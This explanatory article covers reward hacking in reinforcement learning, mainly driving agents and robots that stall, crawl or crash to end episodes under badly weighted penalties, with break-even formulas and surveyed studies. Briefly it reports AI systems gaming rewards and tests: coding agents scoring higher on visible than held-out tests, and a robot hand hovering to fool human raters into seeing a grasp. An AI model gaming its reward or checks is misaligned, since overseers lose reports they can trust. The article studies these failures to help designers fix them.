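# Reward hacking of badly specified penalties: agents that stall, reverse or quit, and how designers revise the reward

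## Rewards, penalties and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the program so that it scores higher in future. Engineers use the method for robots, game-playing programs, driving software and chatbots. Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the program gets a high score in a way its designers did not want.

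A simulated car might be meant to get somewhere, but its score changes only when it crashes, which loses it 100 points. Early in training, it steers more or less at random and crashes often. Driving slowly leads to fewer crashes, so training favours slower driving until the car stops and stays still, because a stationary car never drives into anything.

The car is the agent, the part of the system that chooses actions. Its rule for choosing them, nowadays usually a neural network, is its policy. One run of the task, from a start state to an end state or a time limit, is an episode: here, a single drive. At each step the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, and a negative reward is a penalty. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most systems weight that sum so that later rewards count for less, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues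 (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it in the standard form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. γ ranges from 0, where only the present step counts, to 1, where a distant penalty counts as much as an immediate one.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the car, at full speed, hits a wall on its fourth step. Its rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −100, so its return is −100 × 0.9³, or −72.9. At half speed it hits the same wall on its eighth step, for a return of about −47.8. If it stays parked, its return is 0. Slowing down therefore raises the return even when the car can't yet avoid the wall, and a car that never crashes can only match the parked car's return.

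Designers of driving software know this and usually reward movement as well. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which describes a motion planner for self-driving cars, includes progress in the reward because a planner might otherwise move very slowly to avoid collisions. The reward for movement can be very small. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give a car at most 0.00025 points for each timestep in which it moves along the road at 2.5 metres per second or more. The penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second can be 2 points, as much as the car can gain in 8,000 such timesteps. Whether such a small reward is enough depends on how often the car crashes when it drives. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) treats the weight on speed as the setting that makes a car aggressive or conservative.

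Another common device is a small penalty on every ordinary step, which discourages idling. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates it with a grid in which the agent loses 1 point for each step, gains 50 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling off a cliff, which ends the episode. But this penalty can also give the agent a reason to quit. An agent that wandered for 200 steps without finding the goal would have lost less by walking off the cliff at the start. Ending an episode on purpose to escape further penalties is called early termination. Like stalling, it happens because the agent loses less that way than by attempting the task.

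### True reward and proxy reward

The car's designers wanted prompt, safe trips, and a score that measured exactly this would be the true reward. The crash penalty is a proxy reward, the imperfect measure on which the agent actually trains. An agent can still learn to drive well from an imperfect proxy, but the proxy is a misspecified reward if it ranks some bad behaviour above the intended behaviour. The crash penalty does this because it ranks a parked car above any car that drives with even a slight risk of crashing. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

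The term "reward hacking" makes the agent sound like a cheat. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) complain that it and its synonym, "specification gaming", "unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". The complaint seems right, since the parked car did maximize its reward and the mistake was in how that reward was specified.

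Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the true reward scores them at 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal occurs, so an incomplete proxy can be safe.

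Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are considered, including those that choose actions partly at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Nearly every proxy that anyone would use is therefore hackable, which makes the label less informative than it sounds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving, already earned. The parked car also counts as reward hacking under this definition, because ordinary human driving would earn more true reward.

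### Reward-hacking pressure

Training pushes the policy towards any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the designers intended it, because the reward is the only signal training uses. This reward-hacking pressure acts on every policy in training, including those that turn out well.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a case from a 2021 competition. The agents played NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent would learn nothing if it were rewarded only for that, so designers commonly use the game's running score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Dharna and colleagues write that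 the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable".

A stronger optimiser searches more behaviours, so it is more likely to find a bad one that scores well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a Google DeepMind survey, note that a weak learning algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle on something close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds the loophole. The shift to hacking can come suddenly within a single training run. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps climbing. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of language models that write code, argues that optimising an imperfect reward hard enough will produce hacking in an otherwise well-behaved model.

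More capable models do not necessarily hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much better coding agents did on the tests available to them than on tests the researchers held back. Nearly all the models did very well on the available tests, and the gap was smaller for more capable models, though never zero. Apparently, a capable model is better at working out what the tests are for. More training on a faulty reward can still increase hacking, because exploiting the loophole still raises the reward.

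### Two diagnoses of a stalled agent

An agent may stand still because its reward is misspecified and standing still really is the best policy, as with the crash-penalty car. But the reward may also be right and the learning at fault. An unskilled agent loses points almost every time it acts, so it stops acting before it has learned to act well. It then gathers no new experience and never discovers that skilled action would have earned more reward. This is a failure of exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know.

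The two look identical from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a classroom tool, a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 points for each step before that, and falling into either of two pits ends the episode with a penalty of 10 points. The best route takes eight steps and earns 9.3 points, or 6.38 with a discount factor of 0.95.

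Jueng then changed the reward so that a pit gave 5 points, and in all ten training runs the agent learned to walk into a pit. The agent had failed to learn the better route, though Jueng at first took the result for reward hacking. The nearest pit is four steps away and worth only about 4.0 points after discounting, against 6.38 for the goal. Entering a pit ended the episode, so the agent seldom lasted long enough to find the goal. When Jueng raised the pit's reward to 20, all ten runs again ended in a pit, but this time the pit route was the better one, worth 16.86. The pit route becomes better than the goal when the pit's reward exceeds 7.774, and only then does seeking a pit mean that the agent has learned correctly from a bad reward.

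A penalty can produce the same kind of failure. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back, so it must learn the path by making mistakes and remembering them. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. With no penalty, agents with five kinds of memory network succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of test episodes, and an agent without memory succeeded in 6 per cent. The researchers then deducted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so they consider the best policy unchanged. Success fell to zero for every network. The agents moved around on squares they had found to be safe until they reached the 128-step limit.

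A bonus for reaching unfamiliar squares fixed the problem, and the two best networks then succeeded in 55 to 59 per cent of episodes despite the penalty. Malegaonkar and colleagues tried two bonuses, one of which was worth only 0.3 times the penalty. That bonus was too small to outweigh the penalty, so it seems to have worked by getting the agents moving. A similar penalty caused no such problem in another grid, because agents there had nowhere to wait without being penalised.

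Knox and colleagues note that if the penalty for crashing is heavy, a learner may correctly learn that it does not yet drive safely enough, and get stuck at a standstill. They suggest starting with a light penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the driving improves. This is a temporary form of reward shaping, which adds reward to guide learning, separate from the reward that defines the task. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) reports raising the crash penalty from 100 to 500 points over the first 1,000 training updates for simulated cars merging in traffic.

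More exploration doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong. It would only confirm that parking is the best policy for the car penalised for crashing. A single system can have both a wrong reward and too little exploration. In *Computer Vision Navigation for an Autonomous Vehicle Model Using Reinforcement Learning*, Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated car with a penalty at every step for straying from the centre of its lane and no reward for speed. Leaving the track brought a penalty of 10 and ended the episode. The car learned to crash as quickly as possible, even though standing still on the centre line would have brought no penalty at all. It could not yet hold the centre, and it discovered that crashing ended the penalties before it discovered that standing still avoided them. Fernandes and colleagues then added a reward for speed, which also made parking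 a poor policy.

In Jueng's grid, a computer can work out the best policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. Nobody can do that for real driving, so Knox and colleagues propose a rougher check. The designer changes the bad behaviour just enough to correct it, then estimates the return of both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the learning process is more likely at fault.

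### Where the reward comes from

People supply rewards in three ways. The oldest is to write a formula, as in all the cases so far. A computer can apply a formula millions of times without further human work, but the person writing it has to anticipate everything the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues cite a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The formula rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller formula would also have required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one.

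A person can also watch the agent and give praise or punishment live, as one trains a dog, so no one has to define the task in advance. But the reward then depends on when the trainer reacts and what the trainer thinks the praise is for, while the agent still treats it as points to add up.

In the remaining method, people only compare two short video clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the one that comes closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people favour, and its predictions serve as the reward. People can often recognise a good result that they could not describe in a formula, but they can also misjudge what they see. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers added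 visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training on people's judgements, usually through a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) outline the standard version for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model, which is now the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the term has come to cover several overlapping methods, and some newer ones adjust the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

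The reward model is still a proxy. It reduces everything people might care about in an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, to one number, and it is trained on a limited set of comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that training can then favour whatever tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. Replacing the people with an AI judge passes on that judge's blind spots. Automatic checks of the final answer, common in mathematics and programming, don't depend on taste, but they score a lucky guess the same as a sound derivation.

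## A self-driving car that stays parked

A car that loses 100 points for crashing and gains nothing for arriving scores best by staying parked. Rewarding arrival makes driving the better choice only if the car crashes rarely enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty. How rarely depends on the sizes of the reward and the penalty, and many published reward functions for driving make the penalty so small by comparison that a crash hardly matters. One reason to keep it small is that an untrained car facing a realistic penalty may never start driving.

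### Break-even risk

Suppose a car earns R points for arriving, loses C points for crashing and gets 0 for staying parked. Every trip ends in an arrival or a crash, and the probability of a crash is p. The expected return from driving is then:

(1 − p)R − pC = R − p(R + C)

This is better than the parked car's 0 only if:

p < R / (R + C)

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk, the probability of failure at which acting and doing nothing have the same expected return. If arriving earns 10 points and crashing loses 100, the break-even risk is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. A car that crashes on one trip in twenty averages +4.5 points per trip and should drive, while one that crashes on one trip in five averages −12 and does better parked. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by ten doesn't change the break-even risk, which depends only on their ratio.

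The same reward function can therefore favour driving for a skilled car and parking for an unskilled one. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −45 points, so it learns to stay parked and doesn't get the practice that could raise its average to nearly 10.

Many designers respond by charging the car for idling. If a car that stays parked for the whole episode loses I points, driving pays when:

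p < (R + I) / (R + C)

A 10-point idling penalty raises the break-even crash risk from 9 to 18 per cent. The penalty gets the car moving by making parking worse, so the car drives at risks it would previously have declined. At a 15 per cent risk of crashing, it loses 6.5 points on an average trip but drives anyway, because parking would lose 10. Once the idling penalty exceeds the crash penalty, the car loses fewer points by driving than by parking, even if it is certain to crash.

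In practice, the penalty for idling is usually small. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, deducts 6 points for a collision and 0.05 points for each step below 1 metre per second, to keep cars from learning to stop and wait. A car that waits for 120 steps loses as many points as it would in a collision. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios* (2026) combines small penalties for idling and for every step taken, so that the car doesn't wait or dawdle.

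A penalty for idling also has to outweigh any reward a stationary car still receives. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) train a simulated car to drive through a town and penalize it for staying below 0.6 metres per second for more than a second or two, except at red lights. On the longest routes the penalty grows to 0.75 points per step, but the car also receives up to 1 point per step for being in line with its route, whether or not it is moving. By the published formulas, a well-aligned parked car therefore still gains 0.25 points per step. A separate rule limits this gain by ending the episode after 6.5 seconds without movement, and driving brings far more reward anyway.

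### How a crash penalty slows a car down

The break-even calculation treats the crash risk as fixed, but a car can usually lower its risk by driving more slowly. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let the probability of a crash be av², where v is the speed and a is a constant, so that doubling the speed quadruples the risk. The trip is D metres long, and each second of driving costs c points. A trip at speed v takes D/v seconds, so its expected return is:

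R − (R + C)av² − cD/v

Driving faster raises the expected loss from crashes and lowers the cost of time. The return is highest where a small change in speed alters the two by equal amounts, which happens when:

v³ = cD / (2a(R + C))

Because the speed is cubed, multiplying R + C by eight only halves the best speed. Take a trip of 1,000 metres, a cost of 0.1 points per second, a = 0.0001 and a reward of 10 points for arriving. Different crash penalties then give these results:

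| Crash penalty | Best speed while driving | Crash risk per trip | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8 m/s | 13.6% | +5.9 |
| 100 | 16.6 m/s | 2.7% | +0.9 |
| 138 | 15.0 m/s | 2.3% | about 0 |
| 870 | 8.3 m/s | 0.7% | −8.1 |

With a penalty of 870, the best the car can do by driving is lose 8.1 points, so it stays parked. The main reason is the length of the trip, not crashes. At 8.3 metres per second, the trip takes two minutes and the car loses 12 points for time, which is more than it gains by arriving.

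Parking already becomes the better choice at a penalty of about 138. As the penalty rises from 100 to 138, the best speed falls by only a tenth, to 15 metres per second, and then drops to zero. A designer who watched the car's speed while raising the penalty would get little warning that it was about to stay parked.

The parked car receives no time penalty in this example. If it also lost 0.1 points per second over a 200-second episode, parking would return −20 and the slow drive would be the better choice. A time penalty that applies whether or not the car is moving therefore discourages both crawling and parking.

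If the reward includes no penalty for taking longer, slower is always better. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on simulated highway driving, reports a similar case. The designers first rewarded the car for every second in which its speed was above zero. The car learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative, since crawling earned as much reward as driving fast, so the designers rewarded high speed instead. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a common driving reward with a similar weakness, a small bonus for each step without a collision. A parked car also collects this bonus unless the designer requires movement.

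If the reward consists only of penalties, the car may not move at all. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its driving system with several older designs, including one whose only reward term is a penalty for collisions. Under that rule, staying still is often the best policy, and a car trained without any reward for progress settled at close to zero speed. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that its simulated drivers would have braked to a standstill to prevent collisions. Its designers added a minimum speed, low enough that a driver could still avoid a collision by braking gently. This made the cars accelerate when the road was clear without penalising them for slowing behind another vehicle.

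Discounting makes both a later arrival and a later crash count for less, so it gives the car a reason to hurry only when the trip's expected result is positive and delay would shrink the gain. When the expected result is negative, delay shrinks the loss, and discounting adds to the case for driving slowly.

### Nine driving rewards put to the test

Real reward functions have many more terms than R and C, but we can still work out how they score a parked car. Knox and colleagues did this in a survey of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers closely, often writing to their authors for missing details, and could score nine. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible.

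For each of the nine reward functions, they estimated the undiscounted return of three drives. In one the car never moves, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it reaches its destination. Almost anyone would rather the car stay parked than crash, so a sound reward function should score the parked car higher, but only two of the nine did.

| Task and main source of reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
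|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, points per metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, points for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, points for matching a target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving, points for distance from other vehicles | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout, points for speed | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, points for speed and overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game, points for speed | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
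| Driving through a crowd, penalties only | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at an intersection, 1 point for arriving | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In most of the seven failures, the reward for ordinary driving is far larger than the penalty for crashing. The town car with points for speed earns 600 points per second at 60 kilometres per hour and loses 100 for hitting another vehicle, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty. The car with points per metre loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage. In the town task with the return of −3,711, the reward function penalises the car throughout the episode for falling short of its desired speed. This is in effect a very heavy penalty for idling, and it makes driving better than staying parked at any risk of a crash.

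The preference test considers a certain crash, whereas a real car has only some chance of crashing. Knox and colleagues therefore also looked for the point at which driving and parking score equally. They write p for the probability of arriving, so the break-even risk is 1 − p:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. Solving for p gives:

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

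They then converted this probability into a distance that they could compare with human driving:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip in kilometres

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ends in the crash. For a car with 10 points for arriving, a penalty of 100 and trips of one kilometre, p is 10/11 and the break-even distance is 10.5 kilometres per crash. If the car crashes more often than this, it gets a higher expected reward by staying parked.

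The two reward functions that passed the preference test did worse than this. At the intersection, p is 0.835 and a trip is about 20 metres, so driving beats parking for any car that covers more than 0.11 kilometres per collision. In the crowd, p is 0.962 and a trip is 40 metres, which gives 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but their formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure yields their value of p.)

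The human baseline was the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplied by 37 to allow for drunkenness. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive as safely as a drunk teenager. Under the strictest, which was designed for driving through a crowd, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable.

These estimates are rough, since the distances depend on the assumed trip length and police reports leave out minor collisions. Knox and colleagues also exempt the racing game from real-world standards. But a severalfold error in either direction would not close a 2,000-fold gap.

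In all nine cases an arrival scores far higher than a crash, so the result doesn't imply that the trained cars will crash constantly. A car that can avoid a crash without losing reward elsewhere will score higher by doing so. A weak penalty does harm when driving safely worsens something else that the reward counts, such as travel time. In the speed example, an arrival still scores higher than a crash even with no crash penalty, but the speed that earns the most reward on average is 36.8 metres per second, and at that speed the car crashes on about one trip in seven.

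The survey also does not prove that designers lowered their penalties because cars had stalled. It found that designers commonly tuned driving rewards by trial and error, which fits that explanation, but a designer might also have started with a weak penalty and never had reason to raise it. There is more direct evidence for particular systems. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) keeps the penalty for straying from the route at 1 point, and explains that the car tends to wait for the episode to run out if this penalty is excessive. It also deducts 0.1 points at every step to keep the car moving, and 200 points for a collision.

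### Realistic penalties and beginners

Designers might avoid a realistic crash penalty because it would have to be far larger than the reward for arriving. If arriving earns 10 points and each trip is one kilometre, requiring 2,000 kilometres per collision, roughly the drunk teenager's record, would take a penalty of about 20,000 points. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite an American average of 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, which would require a penalty of about 8 million points.

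Under the lighter of these penalties, a car that is still learning and crashes on half its trips would lose about 10,000 points per trip on average, so it would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own test, because it suggests that a reward function must penalize crashes less for a car to learn to drive.

Cornelisse and colleagues explain why cars stop moving in their simulator, where each car has to reach a nearby goal without hitting anything. A car that acts at random touches the edge of the road much more often than it reaches the goal. The training algorithm estimates how much return to expect, and after so many penalties the estimate becomes too low. Training then makes the actions that led to penalties, such as accelerating, less likely, and the cars stop moving.

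Knox and colleagues give two replies to the objection. The first is that a designer can start from a policy that already drives well, so driving remains worthwhile even under a heavy penalty. The second is the temporary shaping already described, in which the training penalty starts light and grows as the car improves. The true reward keeps its realistic penalty throughout, and once the training penalty reaches that value, the best policy is again the one the true reward favours.

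The break-even formula gives an idea of how fast the penalty could grow. If the car currently crashes on a fraction q of its trips, driving still pays as long as:

C < R(1 − q) / q

If arriving earns 10 points and the car crashes on half its trips, the crash penalty can be up to 10 points before staying parked scores better than driving. The limit is 90 points at one crash in ten trips, 990 at one in a hundred, and 9,990 at one in a thousand. Each time the car becomes ten times safer, the penalty can become roughly ten times heavier. If the designer raises it faster than that, the car may stop driving before it has learned to avoid crashes.

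Designers of walking robots also let penalties grow during training. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot earned reward for moving at a commanded speed and lost reward through several penalties. The designers found that it could learn to stand still, because this reduced several penalties at once. They multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from zero to one, so that the robot learned to follow the command in any way it could before it learned to follow it well.

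Evidence on good starting policies is more indirect. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) trained simulated cars in light traffic before moving them to heavy traffic. These cars learned faster than cars that started from scratch in heavy traffic, and averaged 22 metres per second against 18. The designers also point out that a decent starting model avoids many risky blind attempts. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards its cars throughout training for behaving as a large model of human driving would. This is meant to make the cars predictable to people, but it should also discourage them from staying parked on an open road. Neither study tests whether a good start lets a car learn under a realistic crash penalty.

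### Driving systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent driving systems confirm that cars can stall early in training, but most of their designers have avoided the problem without raising the penalty to a realistic level. Cornelisse and colleagues fixed the collision penalty at 0.75 points, against 1 point for reaching the goal. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a car that hits something once and then reaches the goal still earns 0.25 points, more than a parked car gets. To prevent freezing, they recommend enough exploration for cars to reach some goals by accident early in training. Another option is to remove a car when it collides, without any penalty. The worst possible return is then 0, so the estimate of future return can't fall too low.

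After a day of training on a single graphics processor, 99.8 per cent of the cars reached their goals in unfamiliar scenes, and 0.44 per cent collided. A lenient reward can thus produce fairly careful driving, but the cars still crashed about once every 30 minutes, which is short of human-level safety. Each episode lasts about nine seconds, and cars with distant goals sometimes crashed while trying to squeeze past others in time. These crashes are consistent with the lenient reward, because under its weights a car scores higher by squeezing through with one collision than by waiting and missing the goal.

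In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) write that the final penalty for a collision must be small enough that, early in training, it does not punish the car for setting off. Their car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 point. By these numbers, a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the reward function would fail the preference test that Knox and colleagues propose. The car still has a strong reason to avoid collisions, because after a crash it can't earn points for the rest of the route.

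They compared this rule with the reward function of Roach, an earlier system, which adds up separate rewards for speed, position and direction. The training algorithm improves the policy using batches of recorded experience, and the researchers increased the batch size from 256 samples to 1,024. Under the Roach reward, the average driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions, fell from 34 to 2. On many routes, the car had stopped driving but still earned good rewards for position and direction. Under the simpler reward, the score rose from 21 to 38, and it reached 64 with far more training.

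The Roach reward also led some cars to wait at green traffic lights. A car stopped at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed at every step, and the lights stayed red much longer than green. A car could therefore collect more reward by waiting through the green light until the next red. No crash penalty was involved, so increasing the penalty during training would not have helped.

The closest recent match to a growing penalty is *CuRLA* (2025), which makes traffic heavier and changes the reward function during training. Saleem and Kim describe the change as a collision penalty added partway through. They tested an adapted version without other traffic, and it collided in 75 per cent of episodes on the longest routes. But it received no reward for following the planned route, so the penalty schedule may not have caused the collisions.

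Saleem and Kim's own system raises some weights in five stages. The weight on keeping to a suitable speed rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and the weight on traffic rules from 0 to 1. The crash penalty stays at 60 points, but the bonus for arriving grows with the length of the route and the stage of training, from 75 points on the shortest early routes to at least 1,040 in the final stage. Counting only the penalty and the bonus, the break-even risk rises from about 56 per cent to about 95 per cent. The crash penalty therefore shrinks relative to the bonus during training, the opposite of what Knox and colleagues suggest.

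The car still completed all 20 test drives in the final stage. In a separate comparison, its success rate fell to 55 per cent when the researchers removed both the growing difficulty and the changing weights. But the simulated towns contained no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the car had little to collide with. The penalty for running red lights, which did grow during training, had a weaker effect. Across eight towns, the finished car ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met.

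A car driven by one of the comparison systems could fail to get going even on a very short trip. On routes of 10 to 20 metres, the system succeeded in only 2 of 20 episodes. The car got stuck in eight, ran out of time in six and collided in four. The system's reward function covered lane keeping, speed and collisions but gave no credit for progress along the route.

Other designers vary the crash penalty between cars instead of over time. Sisask et al. use self-play, training cars among copies of themselves, and draw each car's collision penalty at random. For a crash at 10 metres per second, the penalty ranges from 0 to 2 points, while a car earns 0.25 points for each of up to eight waypoints. The policy receives the penalty as an input, so one network learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously. They wanted to fill the roads with varied drivers. This may also help with the standstill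 problem, because cars with light penalties keep driving and the cautious ones share what the network learns from them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a wider range, from 1 to 4 points at the same speed, against 1 point for reaching the goal. Even with the 4-point penalty, a car breaks even at a crash risk of 20 per cent.

Sisask et al. took much of this design from the simulator Gigaflow. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes a policy trained in Gigaflow over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. That is well beyond the American average distance between police-reported crashes, though the policy drove in simulation, among copies of itself. The result suggests that a car can become very safe with enough practice, without a penalty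 that rises on a schedule.

The smaller system that Sisask et al. built did not match this. In 17 per cent of test scenarios on unfamiliar maps, a car became blocked. Some cars had pulled out to pass another vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked, and then neither side gave way. Others stopped in the middle of a tight turn even though they had room to finish it. Sisask et al. suspect that the cars had not met such turns in training. If so, a different crash penalty would not have got them moving.

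## Robots that stand still and robots that crash to end the episode

The parked car loses no reward by waiting, but a robot penalized at every time step does. If the penalties for contact or effort are too large, a robot gets its highest return by standing still. It may do better to crash early and end the episode if the penalty for waiting is too large.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step in an episode of at most 100 steps, and loses another 50 points if it crashes, which ends the episode. A robot that does nothing loses 100 points, and one that crashes on the first step loses 51. Finishing the task in 40 steps loses only 40, so a skilled robot should still do the task.

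A beginner often fails. Let s be the probability that it finishes in 40 steps, and suppose that it otherwise runs out of time. Its expected return from trying is:

−40s − 100(1 − s) = −100 + 60s

The robot does better to crash at once, as Fernandes and colleagues' lane-keeping car did, unless its chance of success, s, is above 49/60, or about 82 per cent.

A crash penalty of 150 removes the reason to crash. But if the designer also charges 2 points of effort for each step in which the robot moves, the robot has a reason to stand still:

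| Crash penalty | Effort cost per moving step | Do nothing | Crash on first step | Finish in 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −100 | −51 | −40 |
| 150 | 0 | −100 | −151 | −40 |
| 150 | 2 | −100 | −153 | −120 |

In the last row even a perfectly skilled robot should do nothing, unless finishing earns a bonus of more than 20 points.

Discounting makes crashing less attractive because it shrinks later step penalties but not the penalty for an immediate crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that does nothing for 100 steps loses about 63 points, still more than the 51 it would lose by crashing. With a factor of 0.95, it loses about 20, so it should wait.

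### Robots that keep clear of the task

*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures in a simulated robot trained to get past other moving agents in tight spaces, such as a hallway wide enough for only one. At each step, the robot was rewarded for the drop in its squared distance to the goal and penalized for energy use, measured as the size of its acceleration plus the size of its turning rate. It also received a large reward for arriving. Whenever the reward for progress was smaller than the energy penalty, the robot stayed still and got stuck.

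The squared distance makes this more likely near the goal. With distances in metres, a 10-centimetre advance earns 1.99 points from 10 metres away but only 0.19 from 1 metre away, although the manoeuvre uses the same energy in both places.

A high collision penalty also kept the robot from reaching its goal. According to Sun and colleagues, such a penalty can teach a robot to avoid a wide area around each obstacle. In the hallway, that area covered the whole passage, so the robot never went in.

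The other agents in the simulator sometimes got stuck too, but they don't learn, so poor exploration during training can't explain it. Each one plans its route by minimising an objective function that includes its distance from the goal and a penalty for coming too close to others. When the penalty was much larger than the distance term, the agents stayed where they were. Sun and colleagues shortened the safety distance when traffic was slow. In 100 random hallway scenarios with three agents, all the runs succeeded with this change, compared with 97 without it.

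Avoiding contact is a worse problem when the task requires it. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button on a box. At each step, the arm earned 2.5 points per unit of distance the button had moved down and lost up to 0.2 points, depending on the force, for hitting any other part of the box. If the units are metres and newtons, a 20-newton knock loses the arm about 0.15 points, as much as it would earn in a step by holding the button down 6 centimetres.

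Braun and colleagues then raised the collision penalty sharply to imitate a badly set reward. They tested Domino, an existing method that trains several policies to solve one task in different ways. Its policies never touched the button, and their returns ended near zero. Braun and colleagues argue that an agent facing too high a penalty avoids all contact, and that the balance between trying new actions and repeating safe ones breaks down.

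Braun and colleagues' own method first searches for complete arm movements that press the button, then trains the policies partly on recordings of those movements. Under the same raised penalty, its returns also fell, but they stayed well above Domino's, and every policy pressed the button. This suggests that pressing the button still earned more reward than leaving it alone and that Domino failed to discover this, although Braun and colleagues call the raised penalty a misspecified reward.

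Exploring by adding random noise to the policy's network did not solve the problem. Even under the ordinary penalty, the arm hit the box so often that the resulting policies tended not to press the button. Searching for complete movements worked better because it gave the arm examples of contact that earned reward.

Walking robots could face a similar choice on difficult ground. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid 90 centimetres tall that follows speed and direction commands and can cross stepping stones and narrow beams, which require precise foot placement. Early in training, such a robot would probably fall there often. If the penalty for a fall exceeded the reward it could get for matching the commanded speed, it would score higher by stopping in front of the stones.

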